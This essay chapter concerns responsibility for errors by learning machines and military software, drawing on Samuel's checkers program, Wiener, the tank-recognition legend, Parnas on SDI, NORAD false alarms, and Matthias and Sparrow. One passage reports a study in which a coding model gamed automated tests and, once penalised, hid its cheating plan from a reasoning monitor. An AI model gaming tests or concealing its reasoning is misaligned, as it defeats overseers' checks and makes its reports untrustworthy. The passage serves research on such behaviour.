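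The program played extremely poorly in the first seven of 28 test games. By the end, people described it as a better-than-average player. At least 20 different features ranked first at some point during the games, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now counted against a position what it had earlier counted in its favour. Samuel found that bad play by an opponent often misled the program, and that it credited spectacular moves for gains that quieter moves had prepared. He revised the method, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. This comparison was also imperfect, because a programming error had stopped Alpha's weights from being copied during part of the tests.

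### A move that nobody chose

A simplified example with two features shows how learning can change a decision. The features are material, the machine's gain in pieces, and mobility, its gain in available moves. At first material has a weight of 6 and mobility a weight of 1, and after some weeks of play the weights are 4 and 2.

| Move | Material | Mobility | Score before learning | Score after learning |
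|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| B | 0 | +3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

Before learning the machine takes the piece, and afterwards it gives up the piece for freedom of movement. (In Samuel's real program the weight on material was fixed. The result would be similar, because with material held at 6, move B scores higher as soon as the weight on mobility passes 1.2.)

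Nobody chose move B, and the programmer, who may never have seen the position, might have played A. But people chose to measure material and mobility, decided how the weights would change, let the machine practise and then relied on it in a game.

On Samuel's view, nothing mysterious happened, because anyone with the final weights can redo the sum and see why B won. He could add that people often intend a result without knowing what it will be. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator wants the right answer, whatever it is. Similarly, the programmer wanted the best move, whatever it was, and if B was best, the machine carried out that intention.

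But suppose B was a blunder, because the machine had practised against opponents who never punished a lost piece. The machine still followed the programmer's rules, but it didn't do what the programmer wanted. Samuel's account of subsidiary intentions therefore fits a machine's successes better than its mistakes, which are what people need to find someone responsible for. The weights also depend partly on the opponents' moves, which the programmer neither wrote nor chose. In war, some opponents would be enemies with a reason to mislead the machine.

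Wiener took the example to show that a maker can understand every step of the learning method and still be unable to predict which move it will lead to. The philosopher Andreas Matthias later based his argument for a responsibility gap on this kind of unpredictability. But the example alone shows only that the maker could not predict a particular move, even though the maker could easily predict that the machine would sometimes favor mobility over material, since that was the purpose of adjusting the weights.

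Samuel's argument was stronger for his own program in 1960 than it is for most learning systems now. He wrote all 38 features used to evaluate board positions himself, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own. He knew of another approach, training a randomly connected network with rewards and punishments, but set it aside as less efficient and far from practical use. Modern image recognition descends from that approach. In the truck case, nobody gave the program a feature called "long tubes on a flatbed", but the training produced something like it.

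### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener's argument about speed applies whether or not a machine can be original, because a machine no cleverer than a person can still finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing. He wrote that people can criticise the machine in principle, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Similarly, a driver whose car moves too fast for human senses may hit a wall before braking.

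Wiener pointed out that control takes information as well as the power to intervene. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot stand, because they get no reliable signals about the position of their limbs. Someone with an off switch has the same problem if they don't know when to use it. Wiener's business example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner may go bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

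The bottle factory is a helpful example because six months is not fast, and the warning still has to arrive before the loss becomes irreversible. Suppose an analyst in the truck case had become suspicious and needed two days to establish that the program mistakes pipes for rockets. At nineteen marks an hour, the program would have marked another 912 vehicles in that time.

Samuel's principle doesn't answer this, because an outcome can follow entirely from what the programmer put in and still arrive before anyone has worked out that it follows. This is true of fixed programs too. A better reply is that speed is dangerous only under certain conditions. Wiener warned about action that is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene. Neither condition held in Samuel's laboratory, where the program usually took about 30 seconds a move and a lost game hurt no one. People who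 deploy a learning machine can sometimes recreate the laboratory's conditions by slowing it down or limiting it to actions they can undo. A missile strike can't be undone, but it can be delayed, though in the truck case the commander had decided that it shouldn't be.

### A wrong goal

A learned error can come from a wrong goal, a wrong lesson drawn from the data, or conditions unlike those in training. The distinction matters because different people can prevent each kind.

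Wiener's example of a wrong goal, which he used again in *God and Golem, Inc.*, was a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games with a faulty definition of victory. Such a machine could win "on points" at the expense of the country's survival. In the 1960 article, he explained that it would have to learn from games, as staff officers do, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change in the meantime.

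Suppose, for example, that a war game awards 10 points for each enemy missile site destroyed and subtracts 5 for each friendly city lost. A first strike that destroys 90 sites and loses 60 friendly cities scores 900 − 300 = 600, while waiting scores 0. A machine that has learned the game perfectly will recommend the strike. More practice won't change this, because the strike is the better move under the scoring rule.

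In this case Samuel was right that someone put the error in. Whoever wrote the rule, or approved it without reading it, could have seen that it gives a city half the value of a missile site. Samuel's paper describes a harmless version of this error. If the programmer reverses the sign of the term for material, the program plays "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and practice only makes it better at this. That is one reason Samuel did not let the program learn the sign of that term. He regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

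He also noted a subtler danger in a footnote. His method rewarded weights that made earlier and later scores agree, but a program could make them agree perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. It would then pass the test without learning anything about checkers. Samuel prevented this by making the program count material as well.

AI companies now encounter this problem in much more capable systems. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that they trained to write software and graded with automated tests. The model learned to make a program exit before all the tests had run, with a code that signalled success, and to skip tests by raising an exception. The researchers wanted working software, but they rewarded passing the tests, and a flaw in the testing setup let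 software that didn't work pass.

They caught many such tricks by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning, where it often stated its plan openly. When they penalised the model heavily for such reasoning, it kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped writing the plan down. The concealment came from an attempt to correct the machine, which supports Wiener's view that makers have only partial control, although Samuel could say that people built the faulty tests and chose the penalty. It also illustrates Wiener's advice to make sure the purpose in the machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation".

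The researchers could hardly have listed these particular tricks in advance. But after such a report, any developer who grades a model with automated tests knows that it may learn to cheat on them, so failing to check for cheating is much harder to excuse.

### A wrong lesson from the data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, told the best-known story about a machine learning the wrong lesson in his essay *Magical Categories* (2008). In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network, a learning system loosely modelled on the brain, to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. The network classified all the remaining photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and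 the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

The reserved photographs could not reveal the mistake, because they came from the same days. If we consider only tanks and clouds, there are four rules that fit every photograph the researchers had. They differ only on two kinds of picture that nobody took:

| The network answers "tank" when | Tank on a sunny day | Empty forest on a cloudy day |
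|---|---|---|
| there is a tank | yes | no |
| it is cloudy | no | yes |
| there is a tank, or it is cloudy, or both | yes | yes |
| there is a tank and it is cloudy | no | no |

A few photographs of tanks in sunshine would have helped a lot to distinguish these rules, but ten thousand more photographs from the same days would not have distinguished them. If the Pentagon's pictures included equal numbers of all four combinations of tank or no tank and cloud or sunshine, the cloud rule would get half of them right, as the story reports.

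Yudkowsky used the story against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that examples never determine a single concept. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side, and the number of ways to sort them into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to that number. Which way a machine learns depends on how it generalises as well as on the examples. People overlook this because the intended concept seems obvious to them. Success on the training problems gives no statistical guarantee if the real problems differ even slightly in context.

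He also warned that the story "might or might not be fact", since he had never found an original source. It is probably not true, as *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions that differ in nearly every detail. Depending on the version, the research took place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War; the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood; and the telltale difference was clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. The earliest printed version in the collection dates from 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book the same year without using that word.

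The story has a plausible source in a real project. In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the company Philco-Ford built a network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. By Kanal's account it worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. Kanal and a colleague, N. C. Randall, published a conference paper in 1964, which mentions no failure. An early report on the research shows that the team was already processing images to remove differences in overall brightness. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles at about that time on a network that could detect tanks in a picture, and suggesting that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the 1964 results may have answered his objection, because they came from images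 reduced to pure black and white. Most likely, people retold his suggestion until it was taken as fact.

Other cases are better attested. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, recalled a friend's machine that could distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky noticed that the two groups of scores had different notes in one corner of the page, and the friend confirmed that the machine used this difference. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also cites a 2019 study of an older type of image classifier that identified horses by a copyright watermark. A popular story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow is misleading, because the researchers deliberately trained that network badly. The essay argues that the tank legend exaggerates the danger, since engineers now routinely vary the brightness of training images and can check which parts of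 a picture affect the result.

Even as a legend, the story helps explain the knowledge condition. Fredkin could suspect the network without access to it, just by looking at the two pictures and asking what else differed between them. Makers who never ask that question can't excuse themselves by saying nobody could have predicted what the network learned. Passing a test on photographs taken on the same days as the training photographs is not much of a defence either.

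### Conditions unlike the training

A machine can also learn a strategy that works well and then meet conditions that the strategy doesn't suit. Wiener noticed that the checkers programs played clumsily at the end of a game. They used the same strategy throughout, and weights that worked well on a crowded board were less suitable when few pieces remained. Samuel reported that after 28 games his program handled the middle game well but had still not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

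The remedy is different from the one for the tank network. To keep the network from learning about clouds, the researchers needed a better sample of the conditions they had in mind. More middle-game positions would not have helped with the endgame. In practice the two problems often occur together, because a wrong lesson may stay hidden until conditions change.

Changed conditions usually reduce a system's accuracy without destroying it. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros measured this in 2011 by training image classifiers on one collection of photographs and testing them on another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36%. Both collections contained ordinary photographs, and no one had tried to fool the classifier.

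Wiener observed that Nelson and Napoleon won battles by studying how particular opponents had behaved before. He also observed that a good chess player must judge how much of an opponent's record is still relevant, because opponents change their methods. A program trained on last year's rocket launchers lacks that judgment unless people supply it. An enemy who learns how the program identifies launchers will try to deceive it, for example by disguising them as farm trucks.

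The pipe truck case involved both a wrong lesson and a change of conditions. The lesson about long loads went unnoticed on the supplier's desert range, where trucks carrying irrigation pipes must be rare, and became deadly among farms. The programmer was best placed to prevent the wrong lesson, and the commander to notice the change of conditions.

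## Relying on a system that cannot be tested under real conditions

The commander in the truck case could have asked for trials on farmland, but some weapons cannot be tested realistically because only a war would supply the right conditions. Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that the planned American missile shield was one of these. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed "Star Wars", grew out of President Reagan's 1983 call for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The shield's computers would have to detect a launch, work out where the missiles were going, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit.

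Parnas had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons work in general. He wrote the essays while serving on an advisory panel for SDI. He concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody could ever have good reason to trust that it would.

In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) asked whether it would be responsible for either superpower to adopt weapons and policies that assume computers will not fail, and answered that it would not. As in Wiener's argument about delegation, people are to blame before any accident happens, because they rely on an untestable system while knowing that they do not know how often it fails.

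### Parnas's reasons

Parnas began with a difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge bends a little more under a slightly heavier load, so engineers who have tested it at 40 and 50 tonnes know roughly what it will do at 45. A program that works for the inputs 40 and 50 may crash at 45. Engineers can test a simple switching device in every possible state, but a large program has far too many states. They therefore find most errors by using the program, and companies release it when the rate of new errors falls to a level managers accept.

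SDI would have made this impossible, for six reasons:

1. The software would need assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle.
2. The enemy would attack the system itself, so nobody could predict which computers, sensors and radio links would still be working. Parnas had seen programs cope with broken parts only where the failures were rare, independent of one another and predictable from experience.
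3. Nobody could hold a realistic trial before the war. Even small changes to aircraft software go through ground tests and then flight tests, and errors still appear in combat.
4. Nobody could repair the program during the battle. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A nuclear war might be over in an hour or so.
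5. The program would have to meet strict deadlines, but its workload would depend on the size and nature of the attack. Engineers could not even calculate the worst case.
6. The system would join many sensors and weapons, each with its own large program, which different teams would keep changing.

Ordinary weapons share some of these problems, but testing and repair usually make up for them, so the third and fourth reasons matter most.

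Parnas also doubted that better methods would help. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to rebuild one of its aircraft programs using the best academic techniques. He expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on eight years later. The techniques reduced errors, but they worked best for people who had built something similar, and nobody had built anything like SDI.

He thought even less of artificial intelligence, which at the time often meant rules of thumb collected from human experts. Programmers added a rule whenever they met a case that the old ones didn't cover, and "one never knows when the program will fail". Besides, no expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. A modern learning system needs examples rather than experts' rules, but an enemy would keep its best decoys hidden until the war.

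Program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, looked more promising. In 1985 the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while a Pentagon study cited by Borning estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million lines. Computers can now check far longer proofs, so program size is a much weaker objection than it was. But a proof cannot show that the specification is right. Borning gives the example of a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. The program could have met its specification, since nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification. Software that writes other software, which is now common, has the same limit because someone must still tell it how to handle such cases.

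### The defenders' replies

John McCarthy disagreed with Parnas, as he had with Weizenbaum. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in his files, replies that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas's objection was that nobody knew what the program should be verified against. Bowyer (2002) describes a public debate at MIT in which Weizenbaum joined Parnas against two of the plan's supporters, including Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left.

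The panel's official answer was the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). As Borning summarises it, the group agreed that software was SDI's most serious problem and recommended changing the shield's design to address it, so that battle stations could work without tight central coordination. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* defended the same idea, arguing that it would let designers divide the software into smaller, more manageable problems. A centralised network, by contrast, might fail completely if one part failed.

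This reply was serious because it addressed Parnas's second and sixth reasons. Losing one station would not disable the rest, and a team could understand one station's program better than a single program for the whole shield. But Borning, drawing on Parnas, pointed out that a station working alone must do everything the whole system was meant to do. The stations would also still affect one another. They would have to share data to track missiles and pick out decoys, and when one station destroyed a warhead, the debris and noise could confuse another's sensors. The designers could find out how well they had understood these effects only in a realistic battle. Decentralising would make the shield less fragile, but it would not address Parnas's third reason.

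In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely sided with the critics. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported the office's conclusion that the shield would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used, though the office itself wrote more mildly of "a significant probability". Two years later the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, warned that SDI's design was still changing radically and that a decision in 1993 to deploy the first phase would be premature. The government ended the programme in 1993 without deploying a shield, so the system was never tested in battle.

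Whether an unreliable shield is better than none depends on what else people do because they have it. If a country keeps its other defences and treats the shield as a bonus, a failure leaves it about where it would have been without one. If its leaders take risks because they believe the missiles can't get through, the same failure could be ruinous. The blame therefore attaches less to owning an untested system than to relying on it. Borning pointed out that if the United States could not trust SDI enough to give up its own missiles, SDI had not made nuclear weapons obsolete. He also noted that a false alarm might trigger the system during a crisis and provoke the other side.

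Parnas reported that several people had told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether that was honest but did not answer. These people clearly meet both conditions for blame, since they knew the promise was false and could have said so. The New York Times (1985) quoted Parnas as saying that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the president that they had "no technological magic".

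### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. If each trial is independent of the others, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers who want to be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses need a run so long that a worse system would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it. They need 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

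*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Running 2,995 realistic trials at one a day takes more than eight years. If the system fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in all. If engineers then fix the fault, the count should start again because the program has changed. Borning quotes an estimate that 20 to 50% of fixes introduce a new error. An army that can run only 20 trials and sees no failures can rule out failure rates above about 14%, but not lower ones.

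Simulations are cheaper than tests under real conditions, and engineers can run thousands of them. But as Borning observed, designers simulate only the events they have thought of. Three thousand simulated attacks would not have shown NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, that radar could mistake the rising moon for a missile attack if the simulations left out the moon.

An enemy weakens even a perfect run of trials, because the arithmetic assumes that the conditions of use are drawn from the same mixture as the conditions of the trials. Imagine that an attacker can choose among 1,000 equally common patterns of attack and that the shield fails against exactly one of them. In random trials it fails once in 1,000 times. An attacker who discovers the bad pattern will use it every time. If *q* is the chance that the attacker discovers it, and the attacker otherwise picks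 at random, the real failure rate is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.001.

If *q* is only 10%, the shield fails about once in 10 attacks, a hundred times as often as in the trials. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and search for weaknesses. This is well worth doing, but even if they find none, there may be weaknesses they missed in the time they had.

A correct calculation can also leave out the main danger. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a system for launching American missiles before an incoming attack could destroy them. He calculated that stray signals would hardly ever match the launch code, and that even at 1,000 stray signals a minute, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the calculation but called it "most misleading", because it covered only one way of starting a war by accident. The proposal would also have had the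 United States launch on evidence from a single kind of sensor.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American missile warning was a much easier problem than SDI. The system ran continuously, and its operators had years of practice. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, radars then tracked the missiles, and NORAD's computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, passed warnings to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers discussed doubtful signals in telephone conferences at three levels, and only the highest level brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 78 first-level conferences about possible threats in 1979, in addition to 1,544 routine ones, but nobody had ever called a conference at the highest level.

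On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack after data for a simulated attack got into the live display during a software test on its warning computers. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Officers had time to see that something was wrong, and the alert ended after six minutes. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and nobody could reproduce exactly what had happened, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

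In the second case, at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officer sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles on the way. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

Officers doubted the attack because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. The Pacific airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. NORAD left the equipment as it was to see whether the fault would recur, and three days later it did, sending the bomber crews back to their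 aircraft.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a machine that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent a test message in the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. The designers had also left out the standard checks for garbled data. The chip caused the alarm only because people had designed a test message that a single changed digit could turn into a warning of nuclear attack.

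### Who answered for the alarms

Before November 1979, NORAD officers had seen the danger of testing on live computers and asked for a separate computer for tests, but their superiors refused for "lack of funds". After the false alarm that month, NORAD got a separate test centre for $16 million. Whoever refused the request had been warned and had the power to act, which meets both conditions for blame, unless the money went to something more urgent.

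No official report named that person. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the alarms to procedural mistakes and too few software checks on outgoing messages. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate, found that four Air Force commands shared management of missile warning. They saw no evidence that this had caused the June alarms, but they wanted one commander in charge. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape because it spared them from admitting that the organisation had failed.

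There was some accountability for NORAD's false alarms. The senators and auditors got explanations and published them, and NORAD changed the test message, added error checks and installed a display of what it was sending out. The follow-up was weaker. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring and saw no evidence that anyone was submitting the quarterly progress reports Congress had recommended. The people most at risk from an American mistake got less accountability. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that there should be "no errors in such matters", Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

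Hart and Goldwater concluded from the June alarms that "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the false information the electronics produced. This is a fair point in favour of SDI's defenders too. The command posts received some sensor data directly and could compare it with what NORAD sent, and the Eastport group similarly wanted battle stations to keep working despite one another's errors. But the officers needed more than three minutes to call off the alert, while SDI's first layer would have had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch.

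The officers who had dismissed warnings as computer errors did so in peacetime. Borning argued that they would be slower to do so in a crisis, and that nobody could test this without deliberately creating dangerous crises. To show how coincidences can accumulate, he described one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received four alarming reports. They heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, which were swans; 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, which were escorting the Syrian president; a British bomber shot down, which had actually broken down; and a Soviet fleet on the move, which was on exercise. One general reportedly feared that these reports would trigger NATO's plan for an all-out nuclear attack.

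SDI's director suggested putting important parts of the shield under automatic control only in a crisis, to avoid accidents in peacetime. Borning replied that a crisis would be the worst possible time for an accident. The director was also in effect admitting that the system couldn't be trusted, which would make the planners more responsible if it went wrong.

### Learning systems

Parnas's argument applies to learning systems with some changes. These systems rarely come with a specification, because developers use learning for tasks that nobody can write exact rules for, such as recognising a launcher in a picture. Each time developers retrain a system they make a new one, and earlier trials become weaker evidence of how it will behave. Language models add another difficulty, because testers can't always tell when one has failed. If a model's summary of 40 intelligence reports is accurate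 but omits the one that mentions a school, someone has to read all 40 to notice. A small change in the wording of a request can also change the answer, so success with one wording is weak evidence about another. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* concludes that designers should exclude AI from nuclear command altogether, because nobody can give sufficient assurance that it will work.

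Most military software is easier to test than a missile shield. An army can run a target-recognition program alongside its analysts, without letting anyone fire on the results, and compare the two. This exposes the program to real weather and farms, and perhaps to a real enemy, though the enemy may not yet have adapted to it. At nineteen marks an hour, the truck program would have produced 3,000 marks in under a week. Many would have shown the same vehicles on the same roads, so they would not count as 3,000 independent trials, and analysts would have needed much longer than a week to check them. Even so, the trial would probably have included a few truckloads of pipes.

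## The argument that no one is responsible when a learned system errs

A trial on farmland would probably have revealed the truck program's mistake before anyone died, so whoever skipped the trial seems to be at fault. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that such care is not always enough. If nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, he thought, it is unjust to blame anyone for what it does, so responsibility may fall on nobody. Wiener, in his dispute with Samuel, also started from machines that surprise their makers, but he concluded that responsibility returns to the people who delegated the decision.

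### The argument from unpredictability

Matthias began with the usual rule for machines, under which an operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, because anyone who has read the manual knows what to expect. If the machine behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

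Sometimes neither is to blame. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. People treat the loss as an accident and share the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias feared that learning machines would make such cases common, including cases where people get hurt. His argument has five steps:

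1. It is just to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict what the machine will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict, even in principle, what it will do in a particular situation.
4. It is therefore unjust to blame them for what it does.
5. So society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas about responsibility cannot bridge.

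The argument treats prediction as part of control, so it merges the knowledge condition with the control condition. Matthias also chose not to separate moral responsibility from legal liability. Because liability does not require fault, this makes the gap look wider than it needs to.

He gave four examples. A Mars vehicle learns from pictures which kinds of ground are hard to cross, but falls into a hole. Lifts in an office tower adapt to the traffic and strand an executive on the 34th floor, causing them to miss a meeting at considerable cost. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist gives a healthy patient a positive diagnosis. A version of Sony's robot dog AIBO, slightly more advanced than the one on sale, learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

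The makers of the Mars vehicle can argue that their method was sound and that the error came from what the machine learned on Mars. This argument is weaker for the cancer program and the toy. The makers of the cancer program deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, so they expected such errors. A company that lets a toy change its own gait in homes with children could have capped the toy's speed.

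### How much control the makers lose

Matthias thought some learning machines were harder to control than others. He described the programmer gradually changing from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms".

| Kind of machine | What its makers keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Every instruction, so that every error is a programmer's error | Nothing |
| Expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules | Facts and rules that they can read and correct | The order in which the program applies them |
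| Neural network | The design, the inputs and outputs, and the training examples | The ability to read what the network has learned, which they can only infer from tests |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error while in use | The method of learning | A finished version to test |
| Genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions by combining the best of many random attempts | The symbols that make up a solution and their meaning | The choice of solution |
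| Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs in the same way | Very little | Authorship of the program itself |
| Autonomous agent, which acts out of its makers' sight | Depends on which of the other methods they use | The chance to notice a fault and step in |

His strongest case is reinforcement learning. If a week-long conference takes place on the 34th floor, the lifts should learn to wait there, and then learn to stop waiting there once it ends. They can learn this only by trying things that sometimes fail. The maker of such a system can't remove every error before delivery, because the machine could not learn without errors.

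The truck program was a neural network that had stopped learning before delivery. The engineers could have tested the finished version on pictures of as many farm vehicles as they liked, and it would have given the same picture the same output each time. Although its error was hard to see by inspection, it would not have been hard to find this way. Matthias's third premise is therefore much less plausible for a system that has stopped learning than for one that keeps learning in the field.

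### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned the problem into an argument against a type of weapon. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew that the soldiers were surrendering and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates for trial in the pilot's place:

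- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who used it anyway took over the responsibility. And if the machine learns and decides for itself, blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander's orders influenced the machine's decision but did not determine it. The more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
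- The machine would be a proper object of blame only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering that we could take seriously. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow's other main premise, from the ethics of war, is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. In practice, courts also can't deter war crimes if they can never convict anyone.

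He thought a weapon should not be used at all if it typically leaves nobody to blame for the deaths it causes, though a single such death does not make a weapon unethical. He thought autonomous weapons would be like this, and compared them to child soldiers. Officers don't fully control a child with a rifle, because the child makes its own decisions, but the child is too young to bear the blame. An army that uses such weapons must therefore wrong either the victims, by holding nobody responsible, or an officer, by punishing the officer for a decision the machine made.

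### The truck case by Sparrow's own tests

Sparrow's argument about the imaginary aircraft probably does not apply to the truck program. The supplier had quoted an error rate from a desert range. If it warned the army that the rate might not hold among farms, the army accepted that risk. If it let the army believe the rate would hold there, it was probably negligent, and Sparrow did not excuse negligence.

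The machine's autonomy does not excuse the commander either. Sparrow accepted that a weapon that is merely unpredictable resembles long-range artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells will land wide and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like this. The truck program has no aims of its own and no reasons for marking the truck, so the commander who uses it is responsible in the same way as the officer.

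Sparrow's list doesn't include the operator, but Sparrow discussed a similar case, in which a computer labels aircraft on a fighter pilot's screen as friend or foe and the pilot shoots one down because its label is wrong. He left open whether we could still hold the pilot responsible, noting that a human veto doesn't remove the problem if the human depends on the machine's advice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, suggests that responsibility can shrink without vanishing. A soldier who kills the wrong person because a defective drone misidentified the target is less responsible than one who does so with a pistol, but still partly responsible. The truck's operator seems to deserve only a small share of responsibility, because the operator had only a few seconds and the eighteen earlier marks had brought no complaint.

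Nobody can punish the machine itself, but this creates no gap in responsibility, since there are people to blame. Sparrow's argument needs a machine that is independent enough that people aren't to blame for its actions, yet not enough of a person to take the blame itself. He admitted that the boundaries of this category are fuzzy. The OpenAI model that learned to cheat on its programming tests comes closer to being such a machine than the truck program does, though people still chose what to reward.

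### Blame for taking a known risk

Many critics reject the premise that blame requires control over the harm itself. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver cannot control the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible, weighed the danger against the wish to drive, and set off. The chapter argues that this is enough to make the driver responsible, and that the same holds for a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing it may kill civilians.

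Matthias could reply that the driver had control when it mattered, in deciding whether to drive. That is a fair defence of his first premise, but it undermines his conclusion, because commanders also decide whether to use a weapon. Like someone who fires a rifle over a hill, the commander controlled whether farm traffic faced the risk, even without controlling which people would be hit.

Nor does the commander need to predict a particular error in order to know that errors will happen. Suppose that 2% of the program's marks are wrong and that the errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one wrong mark among *n* is

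1 − 0.98ⁿ.

At nineteen marks an hour, the chance of at least one wrong mark is about 32% after one hour and 98% after ten. Anyone who knew the error rate could have predicted that there would almost certainly be a wrong mark by the end of the day, though nobody could have predicted which one.

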